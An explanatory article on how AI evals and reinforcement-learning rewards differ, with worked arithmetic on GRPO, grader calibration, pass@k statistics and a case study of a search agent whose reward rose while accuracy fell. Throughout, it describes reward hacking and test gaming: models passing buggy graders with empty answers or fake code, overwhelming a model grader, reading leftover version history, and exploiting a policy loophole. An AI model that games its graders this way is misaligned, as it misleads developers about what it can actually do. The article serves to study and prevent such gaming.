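# Evals and training rewards in AI engineering, and why the two come apart

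## What an eval does and what a reward does

An eval (short for evaluation) is a test of an AI system, made of tasks and a way of grading the results. People use the results to make decisions, such as whether a new version is ready for users. A reward is a score that a training algorithm uses to make some of the system's outputs more likely and others less likely. Both are now central to building large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and they often share the same tasks and grading code. Even so, a model's reward can climb during training while its eval results stay flat or fall, and an eval can stop measuring anything of interest after a team has worked hard to raise scores on it.

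### The parts of an eval

A task is a single problem with a defined input and a defined condition for success. An attempt is one run of the system at the task. A grader turns the result of an attempt into a score, and can be a piece of code, a second model or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 engineering guide, gives the example of an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) whose task is to book a flight. The agent may finish with a message that the flight is booked, but the task succeeds only if a reservation exists in the database, so the grader should check there.

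Code graders are cheap and give the same result every time, but they tend to reject correct answers in forms their writers did not foresee. Model graders with written criteria can grade free-form answers, but their grades vary, and someone has to check them against those of human experts. Human graders are the most trusted, but they are slow and expensive.

An eval's score is usually the share of attempts that pass. People draw conclusions by comparing it with the score of another system, such as last month's version or a competing model. The comparison takes some care, because a language model gives different answers on different runs, so the score changes even when nobody has changed anything. In his 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Nathan Lambert gives standard deviations of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points for common benchmarks over three runs, and advises treating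 a one-point gap between two companies' announcements as noise. Anthropic also has a rule that its staff don't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts, the full records of what the system did.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to favour what scored well. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how probable each possible answer to a prompt is. The model picks its answers at random according to those probabilities, so eight attempts at one task will usually produce somewhat different answers, and RL adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more probable.

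Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty graders in RL, set out the version now common for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The algorithm samples a group of answers to one task. The grader gives each answer a reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithm then works out each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

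Finally, it adjusts the weights slightly to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, then moves on to the next task.

If two of eight answers pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is +2.65 and the seven failures have −0.38 each, so a lone pass is reinforced most strongly. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The calculation uses only the scores, not the text of the answers.

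An environment consists of the tasks, the tools the model may use on them, and the grader. One environment might be a copy of a holiday-rental website, with tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026), published in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gives this example and draws on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build environments.

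### Where the two jobs differ

A person reads an eval's score, usually one number for many attempts, and can discount it. A training algorithm receives a reward for every attempt and acts on each reward. A team might run an eval each time it releases or changes its product. By contrast, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, an ETH Zurich study of faulty graders, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) scored 256 answers at every training step.

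A grading mistake has different effects in an eval and in training. On one flight-booking task in a public benchmark, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the people who wrote the task had foreseen, but the grader failed it. Because this was an eval, the mistake produced one wrong mark, and Anthropic could explain why it was wrong after looking at what the model had done. In training, the same mark would have pushed the model away from the better solution every time the task came up.

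Partial credit is useful in an eval but not essential. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, then fails to process the refund, is better than one that fails at once, and a pass-or-fail score hides that difference. A task that every attempt passes is still useful in an eval because it can catch later failures. In training, a task is useless if every attempt gets the same score, so scores have to vary, either through partial credit or because the model sometimes succeeds. Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One of them said you might replace a task with something harder once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

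Training also needs a broader set of tasks than an eval does. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks, drawn from real failures, a great start for an eval, because early changes to a product have large effects that show up even in a small sample. A training set needs many more, spread over a range of difficulty, so that the tasks the model always fails at first become learnable once it has mastered the easier ones. This gets expensive at $200 to $2,000 per task, the range Barber and Denain heard most often. Gaps in the set also do more harm in training. If every task calls for a web search, the model will learn to search for everything. Even when Anthropic's staff were only using evals to tune web search in their chatbot, they had to add questions that the model should answer from memory.

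### One grader in both jobs

Suppose a model always solves 70 of an eval's 100 tasks and never solves the other 30. On each of those 30, the model returns an empty answer in 1% of attempts, and a bug makes the grader pass empty answers. The grader correctly fails the model's other attempts at those tasks. The average score is then 70 + 30 × 0.01 = 70.3, while the true score is 70. That 0.3-point error is small compared with the noise in most benchmarks and would change hardly any decision. In about three runs out of four (0.99 to the power 30 is 0.74), the model returns no empty answers and the eval shows exactly 70.

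The same grader can also be used as a reward. RL often includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the objective as the average reward minus β times a measure of the distance between the new model and the old one. At the optimum, each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, training therefore multiplies the odds of a passing answer by exp(b), where b is 1/β and a larger b means harder training.

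The empty answer starts with odds of 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101. Multiply by exp(b), and turn the odds back into a chance by dividing them by one plus themselves:

| b | exp(b) | Odds of an empty answer | Chance of an empty answer | Wrong passes on the 30 tasks | Grader's reading | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0101 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 70.3 | 70 |
| 5 | 148.4 | 1.50 | 60.0% | 18.0 | 88.0 | 70 |
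| 10 | 22,026 | 222.5 | 99.6% | 29.9 | 99.9 | 70 |

The model learns nothing from the 70 solved tasks, because every attempt passes and every advantage is therefore zero. Scores differ only on the other 30, and only because of the grader's mistake, so the model learns only to give the empty answer. A pass rate of one percent doesn't reveal the problem either, because it falls between one success in 128 attempts and one in 64, roughly the range where practitioners would call a task hard but worth training on.

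The grader here is a proxy, meaning that it measures passes as a stand-in for the solved tasks the developers want. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, and the empty answer is a small example. It requires neither tampering with the grader nor intending to cheat. The standard illustration, which AI Engineer's *RL Environments and Simulators* includes, is a boat-racing game on which OpenAI trained an agent in 2016. The scoring rule worked as its programmers had written it, but the agent collected points by going in circles and hitting targets that kept reappearing, crashing as it went and never finishing the race.

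The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Wang and colleagues explain that high scores indicate quality early in training, but strong optimization then moves the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the data used to train the grader, and high scores on those answers no longer indicate quality.

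### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the model cannot learn to solve any of the 30 tasks, although training is meant to teach it to. Suppose it finds a true solution in 1% of attempts and returns the empty answer in another 1%. Both score 1, so training raises both equally. At b = 5, each reaches about 38% of attempts, the true score rises to 81.3, and the measured score rises to 92.6. The developers would then see real progress plus about 11 false points, which are probably harder to notice than if the model had made no real progress.

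The example also treats each task separately, but the model uses one set of weights for all of them, so a habit rewarded on hard tasks can spread to tasks the model used to solve. On the 70 solved tasks, an empty answer scores as well as a right one, so the reward doesn't discourage empty answers, and the number of tasks the model really solves can fall below 70. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed into short openers such as "Solution", with no reasoning after them, which the model acting as grader kept passing. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, 5 of 10 repeated runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

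A real run may never reach the end point the formula gives, because training can reinforce only the answers that appear in its samples. In groups of eight samples, an answer with a 1% chance appears in about 8% of groups.

The biggest simplification is the assumption that the model can repeat the grader's mistake at will. Egashira and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models on sums of decimals, where a program can check every answer exactly. They deliberately added errors to the grader and kept the exact check for comparison. Moderate random errors slowed learning but made little difference to final accuracy. Passing any answer that contained a particular word did more damage, and how much depended on the word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then mostly did the sum properly, but their accuracy levelled off too low. When it was "python",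 they learned to write something resembling program code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% in that case, against 85.6% with a sound grader. Such a collapse could happen even when the grader passed very few wrong answers at the start.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, got a much milder result from errors that nobody had planted. Zhang trained a small coding model twice on the same 250 programming tasks, once using the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and once using roughly a hundred other tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions finished only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks. The share of wrong programs that the weak tests rewarded did not grow over 400 steps. About half of those programs had real bugs, but they looked like honest attempts and mostly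 differed from one another, so training had no single trick to amplify. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer runs.

### One artefact or two

Many people who build evals and RL environments see no difference in kind between them. Prime Intellect, which hosts a public collection of environments, calls RL environments and agent evals "basically the same thing": a dataset, a harness (the software that runs the tasks) and scoring rules. NVIDIA's *Environments*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Gym software, describes using the same grader's scores as accuracy figures in evaluation and as the reward signal in training. *Everything Is a Rollout* (Shaw and Marten, 2026), a talk about the Harbor framework for running agents on tasks, goes further. Each run produces a score and a record of what the agent did. Developers can average the scores to get an eval result, pass them to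 an RL algorithm, or use the records themselves as training examples.

This seems right as a description of the trade. The environments that Barber and Denain asked about are used for RL, benchmarking and producing training examples, and the same firms build them for all three. An employee at one startup estimated that requests for RL were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. One researcher thought the people best at writing training tasks were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". But interviewees most consistently named resistance to reward hacking as what makes an environment good, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". They still put this first even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

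That worry is the main argument for keeping evals and rewards separate. A rough eval can be very useful. Checking that a program compiles, or that a reply to a customer mentions the order number, tests something necessary but far from sufficient for success. Still, if a model has never trained on the check, its work is usually decent when it passes. A team can write dozens of such checks quickly and learn something from them. If the team uses them as rewards, training will favour programs that compile and do nothing. On this view, a developer should write fewer graders for training than for testing, and make the training graders very hard to fool.

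*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered short factual questions. They received a reward of 1 if a second model, the grader, accepted the answer, 0 if it rejected the answer, and 0.5 for "I don't know". At its default setting, the grader accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. In an eval, this would inflate the score, and hand-checking a sample of answers would correct it. As a reward, it meant that answering averaged 0.7 to 0.8 while "I don't know" received 0.5, and the models learned to answer everything.

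Still, an imperfect reward does not always get exploited. Zhang's weak tests did little measurable harm as a reward. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. Evals, too, can tolerate an imperfect grader only while nobody is trying to raise the score. Lambert describes evals inside the large laboratories as "more of a training target than a monitoring lens", with teams working to raise scores on fifty or more of them. Even choosing among finished versions of a model by their scores puts some pressure on the grader.

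A grader's error rate on old answers is a poor guide to which errors a model will find once training starts. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring the grader's wrong passes on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. Either check would catch the problem in the 100-task example. At b = 5, 18 of the 88 passing answers are blank, so anyone who read a dozen passing answers would very likely find a blank one.

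## An eval suite for an agent product

Most companies that sell an AI agent don't train its model. They choose another company's model, write its standing instructions (the system prompt), build the tools it can call, and write the program that runs it in a loop. An eval suite is a collection of evals that a team reruns to track one system over time. The suite affects this kind of product only when people read the scores and change the prompt, the tools or the model.

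The guide that Anthropic published in January 2026 is mostly about this kind of work. Its examples are Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the agents of two customers, the video editor Descript and the app builder Bolt. Claude Code's developers at first relied on feedback from Anthropic staff and outside users. They later added evals for narrow behaviors, such as concise replies and correct file edits, and then for vaguer ones, such as over-engineering. Descript built its evals around three requirements for its agent, which were to avoid breaking things, do what the user asked, and do it well. People graded the results at first, and models later took over most of the grading. Bolt started on evals when its agent was already widely used, and took three months to build its system. The system automatically inspects the code the agent writes, uses other agents to test the finished apps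 in a browser, and has models judge whether the agent followed its instructions.

### Building the suite

Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 tasks for a first suite. A team can find them in its bug tracker, its support queue and the checks that developers run by hand before each release. Waiting makes the suite harder to build, because the team then has to work out from a live product what the product was supposed to do. Descript takes its tasks directly from users. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a system that replays real user projects after a model change and reports quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours.

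Each task needs a pass condition clear enough that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work, asked the agent to write a script without giving a file path, but the tests looked for the script at one particular path, so an agent could fail without making a mistake. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, which is a known answer that passes all the graders. If the reference solution fails, the problem is in the task or the grader. A task is also probably broken if a strong model fails it in all of a hundred attempts.

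Faults like these can distort a score badly. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce some of the results exactly. After fixes and with a less restrictive program around the model, it scored 95%. Public coding benchmarks have had broken tasks too.

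The suite also needs tasks where a behaviour should not occur. Anthropic's web search evals, for example, include questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Without them, any prompt that made the model search more would have scored at least as well as the old one, even if the extra searches were unnecessary. The team needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the eval to get the balance between searching too much and too little right.

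Every attempt should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some internal evals, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Resetting everything can be a lot of work. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a startup that hoped for a shortcut in testing its agent, which repairs computer infrastructure. Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, advised the startup to build a simulated cluster of machines, fill it with realistic data, recreate past incidents and make the whole thing rewindable.

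### Choosing and calibrating graders

Anthropic advises using code as the grader where possible, models where necessary, and people mainly to check the model graders. One task can use several kinds of grader. When a customer wants a refund, code can check that the ticket is closed, that the refund went through and that it didn't exceed $100. A model can judge whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

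Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the eval's designers didn't foresee. Arize, which sells evaluation software, wants teams to grade the route as well as the result, since an agent can reach the right result through risky commands or lucky retries. A team can follow both recommendations by scoring the result and failing a route only if it includes a step the product forbids, such as paying a refund before checking who the customer is.

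To calibrate a model grader, a team has experts grade a small reference set, has the model grade the same items, and reads the cases where they differ. The agreement rate alone is not enough. If experts fail 10 of 100 replies, a model that passes every reply agrees with them 90% of the time but misses every bad reply. Disagreements often come from the rubric (the written grading criteria), which may leave some preference undefined. Sometimes the experts also disagree among themselves about what makes a good reply. The team then rewrites the rubric and compares again.

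Anthropic suggests grading each criterion in a separate model call and letting the grader answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't have to guess. Arize also recommends that the grader cite the passage it based its decision on, and that teams recalibrate whenever they replace the grading model. Otherwise, a new grader can change the score even though the product hasn't changed.

### Reading the transcripts

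Even a well-built suite can mislead. When Buleandra tested a new model on a data-analysis eval, it scored nine points higher than its predecessor, and he was about to report this to Anthropic's researchers as a real gain in ability. But he read the transcripts first and found that the new model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This is reasonable practice, but it also avoided a bug in the harness. After he fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

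The flight-booking task that Opus 4.5 failed is a less clear case. The customer had a basic economy ticket, which the airline does not allow passengers to change, and the task's writers expected the agent to refuse. But the policy lets any passenger change cabin, so the model proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights, which the better ticket allowed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this solution insightful and legitimate, but adds that in other contexts a clever path around a restriction could count as reward hacking.

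The answer was better for the customer, but the airline might not agree. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the model's system card, Anthropic's technical report on the release, about a follow-up test. When the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent every path to a change, the model stopped using the loophole. The original wording did not make that purpose clear. Two experts should reach the same verdict on a task, so this one needed rewriting whichever answer you prefer, and the score alone could not have revealed the problem.

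### Capability evals and regression evals

A capability eval tests the agent on tasks at the edge of its ability. It should start with a low pass rate, so that the team has something to improve. A regression eval checks that the agent can still do what it did before. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop means something has probably broken.

Tasks can move from the capability suite to the regression suite. Suppose an agent can rarely fix a bug that spans several files, and the team puts ten such bugs in its capability suite. After months of work on prompts and tools, and perhaps a switch to a better model, the agent fixes nearly all of them. The ten tasks can now show little further progress, so the team moves them to the regression suite, runs them on every change, and needs harder tasks for the capability suite. The code-review company Qodo was unimpressed by Opus 4.5 at first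 because Qodo's short coding evals did not capture the model's gains on longer work, and it had to build new ones.

Regression tasks also come from incidents. Claude Code's team uses an automatic reviewer to check code changes. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to an eval set so that later versions of the reviewer have to catch it. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team described this practice in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Similarly, a company that retrains its own model several times a day can require each new version to pass an eval suite before release.

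### One success or every success

Because an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, a team has to decide what "can do the task" means. Two measures are common. For one task with a pass probability p on each independent attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes

pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k attempts pass

An agent that passes 75% of the time has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%. With ten attempts, the figures are almost 100% and about 6%. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can generate ten versions of a function and keep one that works, while pass^k matters to a company whose agent answers customers, since each customer expects it to work.

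A team has to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average them, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains. If an agent always passes three tasks and always fails a fourth, its average pass rate, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 75%, because retrying never changes the result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent passed 34.4% of attempts. Putting that average into the formulas would give a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%, but the task-by-task figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent passed some tasks much more often than others.

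With few attempts, cubing the observed pass rate also overestimates pass^3 on average, because cubing enlarges upward errors more than downward ones. If an agent passes 7 attempts out of 10, this method gives 0.7³, or 34%. The unbiased method takes every group of three among the ten attempts and computes the share in which all three passed, which is 35 out of 120, or 29%.

### How many tasks are enough

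A score also depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite. Statisticians measure this with the standard error, the typical distance between a score on a sample of tasks and the score on all the tasks that might have been in it. For pass-or-fail tasks with one attempt each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks that passed and n is the number of tasks. At a score of 75%, 50 tasks give √(0.75 × 0.25/50), or 6.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 63% to 87%. With 500 tasks the standard error is 1.9 points and the interval runs from about 71% to 79%. Ten times as many tasks make the estimate only about three times as precise.

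This is why a small suite is good enough early on but not later. Suppose a new prompt raises the score on 50 tasks from 50% to 75%. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so a 25-point gain is very unlikely to be luck. A rise from 75% to 78% on the same suite could easily be luck. Miller recommends running both versions on the same tasks and comparing them task by task, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both and that shared variation cancels out. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls by about 30%. Even then, a team would need roughly 800 tasks for the confidence interval around a three-point gain to exclude zero.

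The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If a suite contains the same question in ten languages, or several questions about one document, the true error is larger than the formula gives. On one reading benchmark, Miller found it was three times as large.

Repeating the same tasks only partly substitutes for writing new ones. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 different tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3. More attempts per task barely reduced the correct figure, because they add no information about tasks outside the suite. Repeated attempts do make the estimate more precise if the team only wants to know how the agent does on these particular tasks, which is roughly what a regression suite is for.

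They are worth having in any case, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that the highest and lowest scores from complete runs of an unchanged agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature (how randomly it chooses words) to zero did not remove the differences.

### How the suite steers the product

Developers who tune a product against a suite keep the prompts and tools that score well. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes writing tasks that resemble real requests, running the agent on them, and looking for places where it gets confused. In one case, Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse, and the developers fixed this by rewording the search tool's description. They also pasted transcripts into Claude Code and had it rewrite the tools.

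Repeatedly tuning tools on the same test tasks is also optimization, and it can fit the tools to the quirks of those tasks. Anthropic's developers guarded against this by holding out some tasks that nobody used for tuning. The improved tools did better on those tasks too.

Wu told Willison that the team also runs its whole eval set on each new model before switching to it, to make sure, for example, that Fable is "strictly better" than Opus 4.8. The team also ranks user complaints, such as Claude Code telling people to go to sleep, or finishing two parts out of five and asking whether it should continue. It builds evals for these one by one, so the loudest complaints get measured and fixed first. Wu said the evals did not cover everything, and that the team was not completely confident that a change to the system prompt was an improvement.

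A change to Claude Code in April 2026 shows why that caution is justified. Its developers wanted the new Opus 4.7 to write less, so they added a line to the system prompt that limited it to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality, and they released the change on April 16. Users were already reporting that Claude Code had become worse, partly for other reasons, so the developers investigated by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a wider set of evals. One of these evals showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the line on April 20. Anthropic describes the incident in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* and promises to run a broad suite of evals for every future change to the system prompt. The first set of evals missed the drop because it did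 not test whatever the line damaged.

### Whether a small team needs one

Many developers would say it's enough to try the product by hand, have staff use it every day and listen to users. Anthropic concedes that teams get surprisingly far this way, and many products have gone beyond the prototype. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of agents already in use, reports that 15 of its 20 case studies had no benchmark set. Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of product teams, also counts informal "vibe checks" as an essential first step.

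Willison's *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* quotes Hamel Husain, who teaches a course on evals, as saying that evaluation took 60–80% of development time in his own projects. The Claude Code team still relies on Anthropic's employees to try new features first, and releases them to the public only if enough employees keep using them.

The events of spring 2026 partly support this view. Apart from the word limit, Anthropic traced the complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasons, and to a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. Neither the evals nor staff use reproduced the problems at first, and the developers found them through user reports. The evals had, however, measured a slight loss of quality from the lower default, which the developers judged worth the gain in speed. Users disagreed, and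 Anthropic reversed the decision.

Anthropic replies that without evals a team can only react. Users say the agent feels worse, and nobody can tell whether that is true, which change caused it, or whether the fix has broken something else. The same events support this. Complaints began in early March, but the developers had trouble separating them from the normal variation in feedback. Staff missed the bug in their own use, partly because an internal experiment and a separate display change hid it. Once the developers had a broad enough eval, they could trace the 3% drop to one line of the prompt. They could not have done this from user feedback alone.

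Many teams seem to feel the lack of good evals. *AlphaEval* (2026), a paper introducing a benchmark of business tasks, includes a survey of 27 companies with AI products. It found that 63% had low confidence that their model updates improved the product, about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. These figures don't show that formal evals would have raised that confidence, and much of the advice in favour of evals comes from companies that sell evaluation tools or models. Still, a few dozen tasks take little work compared with a full evaluation programme. A team with an early prototype can probably do without them, but a team that has users and changes its prompt every week will find it hard to know what each change did without them. User feedback will remain its best source for problems that nobody thought to test.

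### When to train instead

A team with a working eval suite has most of what it needs to train a model, but Will Brown and Florian Brand of Prime Intellect, which sells such training, advise leaving training until last. According to hamel.dev's *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model*, they recommend first reading the transcripts to see what is failing, then fixing the eval and its environment, then improving the information the model receives and the program around it. Their example of fixing the eval and its environment is Terminal-Bench 2, where allowing five times as long for each task raised a score from 46.3% to 60.97% with no change to the model.

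After that, they recommend training only if software can verify a correct answer automatically and the model scores above 0 and below 100 on the eval. The score can't be 0 or 100 because training needs results that vary. Requiring automatic verification rules out many products. For example, an insurance agent in *Measuring Agents in Production* gets feedback only from later events, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

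Fourteen of the 20 companies in that study used models without further training, five adjusted the weights by training on examples, and one used models trained with reinforcement learning. The teams found training laborious and had to repeat it whenever they moved to a newer base model, while a prompt was easier to carry over. Two teams said that existing models already met their needs. Three of the four cases with strict time limits had trained their models, so a need for fast answers may be one reason to train.

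The gap between pass@k and pass@1 gives some idea of what training could add, because it reflects tasks the model can solve but doesn't solve reliably. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model from the Qwen family before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Its pass rate on a single attempt rose by 4 to 14.5 points, depending on the type of business. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost vanished. Training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time. Banking support had the largest average gain, but the measured pass rate still fell on 28 of its 104 tasks. Some of those drops were surely chance, but a team would need its regression suite to find out which.

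## A search agent whose training score rose while its accuracy fell

A company that trains its own model gets a reward score at every training step, but that score can rise while the model gets worse. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run where this happened. The book is one practitioner's record of training language models on one or a few graphics processors, including the failures. Verma admits that most of its small gains rest on too few repeated runs to rule out luck, so the run is a detailed case and can't establish a general rule. Researchers at OpenAI produced the same pattern under controlled conditions in 2022, and their formulas help explain it.

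### Five rewards added together

The agent was a model with 4 billion parameters that answered factual questions using a search tool over a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Verma first rewarded it only for correct answers, and its accuracy levelled off below that of Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters. Two versions of the agent could also have the same accuracy even though one searched and used what it found, while the other ignored the tool and answered from memory. An agent that relies on memory will probably do badly on anything it never memorised.

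Verma therefore decided to reward good searching as well, with a grader that scored five things:

| Component | What the grader looked at | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Overlap between the answer and the reference answer (F1) | Adds 0 to 1 |
| Grounding | Whether the answer's words appear in the passages the agent found | Adds |
| Cost | Number of searches and turns | Subtracts |
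| Redundancy | Similarity between the agent's queries | Subtracts |
| Action validity | Malformed calls to the search tool | Subtracts |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). If the reference is "Ouagadougou" and the agent answers "Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso", precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. Verma tested the agent with exact match, a stricter measure that scores this answer 0.

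The reward was a weighted sum:

reward = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × malformed calls

### Where the curves parted

Between steps 500 and 1000 of training, the agent's average exact-match score on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to about 19.9%, while its training score rose to about 0.50. The agent's behaviour also looked good, with grounding at about 88% and only about one search per question.

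Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1302, but Verma's table of results shows accuracy already down 7 points at step 1000. The table is more reliable because it records measurements, so the divergence began before step 1000, and probably after step 500. At step 1302 the whole run collapsed, with the agent's outputs growing until they hit the length limit. Verma suspected the limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1416, and Verma concluded that the reward was at fault.

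The table doesn't show how many questions the two accuracy figures are based on. Verma used six benchmarks, at first with only about 36 questions from each. If the figures come from that small eval, the fall is about 1.7 standard errors, which could happen by luck about one time in ten. With 500 questions per benchmark, it would be more than six standard errors. Accuracy also fell in another run with the same kind of sum, which makes luck less likely.

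### Why the sum could be gamed

Each part of a sum pays out whatever happens to the others. Here is an example with made-up numbers. Grounding is worth 0.5 and each search costs 0.1. A thorough agent makes three searches, gets 40% of questions right and grounds 60% of its answers. A quick agent makes one search, copies a phrase from the first passage it finds, gets 30% right and grounds 90%. Their average rewards are:

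thorough: 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.3 = 0.40

quick: 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 − 0.1 = 0.65

Training on this reward would turn the thorough agent into the quick one. The reward would rise by 0.25, and the agent would get a quarter fewer questions right. This fits the figures at step 1000, when the agent made one search per question and grounded nearly nine answers in ten. Several of Verma's benchmarks contain questions that need two or three searches. Verma also writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but one search per question doesn't support that.

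Verma argues, mostly correctly, that changing the weights would only move the problem. If the reward for grounding were 0.1 and the penalty for each search 0.02, the thorough agent would score higher, 0.40 to 0.37, but the extra rewards would be too small for the agent to learn much from them. A developer would also have to guess in advance how much accuracy the agent could trade away.

A reward that isn't a sum of this kind can also fail. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, describes RL experiments that used the benchmark's grader as the reward. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the model that did part of the grading and led it to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this.

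### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma's fix was to multiply the four extra components by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × malformed calls)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gate, F1 × σ(F1), is 0 when F1 is 0, so a completely wrong answer now gets no reward for being well grounded. The gate is 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1.

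In the example, suppose that both agents ground all their correct answers. A correct answer then earns the thorough agent 1 + 0.73 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 1.15, and the quick agent 1 + 0.73 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 1.29. Multiplying by how often each is right gives average rewards of 0.46 and 0.39, so training now favours the thorough agent. The gate limits how much accuracy the agent can give up and still gain reward, but it doesn't rule out the trade. Verma therefore goes a little too far in saying that the model can no longer trade correctness for good behaviour. If the thorough agent were right only 33% of the time, the quick one would still earn more, 0.39 against 0.38.

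Verma prefers a smooth gate to one that opens abruptly at a correct answer, partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. RL doesn't need that, since the algorithm uses only the scores. The smooth gate probably helps by giving partial credit, so that a nearly correct answer with good grounding scores slightly more than a nearly correct guess. The gate also works only if the agent gets some answers right to begin with. If F1 is close to 0 on almost every attempt, the gate never opens and the agent learns nothing from the extra components. In that case, Verma advises training on worked examples first.

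Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking. In Verma's comparison runs, training on F1 alone collapsed within about 600 steps, with the agent making far too many searches. The ungated sum avoided collapse but did worse than the gated one. Verma concludes that the extra components prevent collapse and that the gate improves what the agent learns. The runs meant to test whether each component was necessary were inconclusive because one ran out of memory, Verma paused another, and a third was still waiting to start.

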